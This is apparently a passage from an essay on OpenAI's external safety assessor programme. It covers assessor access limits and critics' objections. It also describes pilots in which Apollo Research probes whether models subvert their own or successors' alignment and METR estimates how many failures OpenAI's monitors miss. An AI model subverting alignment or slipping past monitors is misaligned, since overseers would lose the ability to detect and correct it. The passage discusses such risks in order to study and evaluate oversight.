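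Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. This resembles the weak point of the chain, where a judge chooses the next judge. A company that can pick its assessors and limit what they see has some control over their verdict, even if it doesn't edit the report.

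Critics soon said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge, which seems correct on the published terms.

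The pilots may still produce evidence that no chain of models could produce about itself. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, a version of Thompson's attack that a model might carry out by itself. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

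The inductive argument depends on what share of failures the monitors catch, and METR's work could provide an estimate. If METR finds 20 failures in that run and OpenAI's monitors had flagged 15 of them, the monitors probably catch about three quarters of the failures that METR can find. The estimate would leave out failures that neither can detect, and there could be many of these if METR has to rely on AI analysts that miss the same kinds of failures as the monitors.
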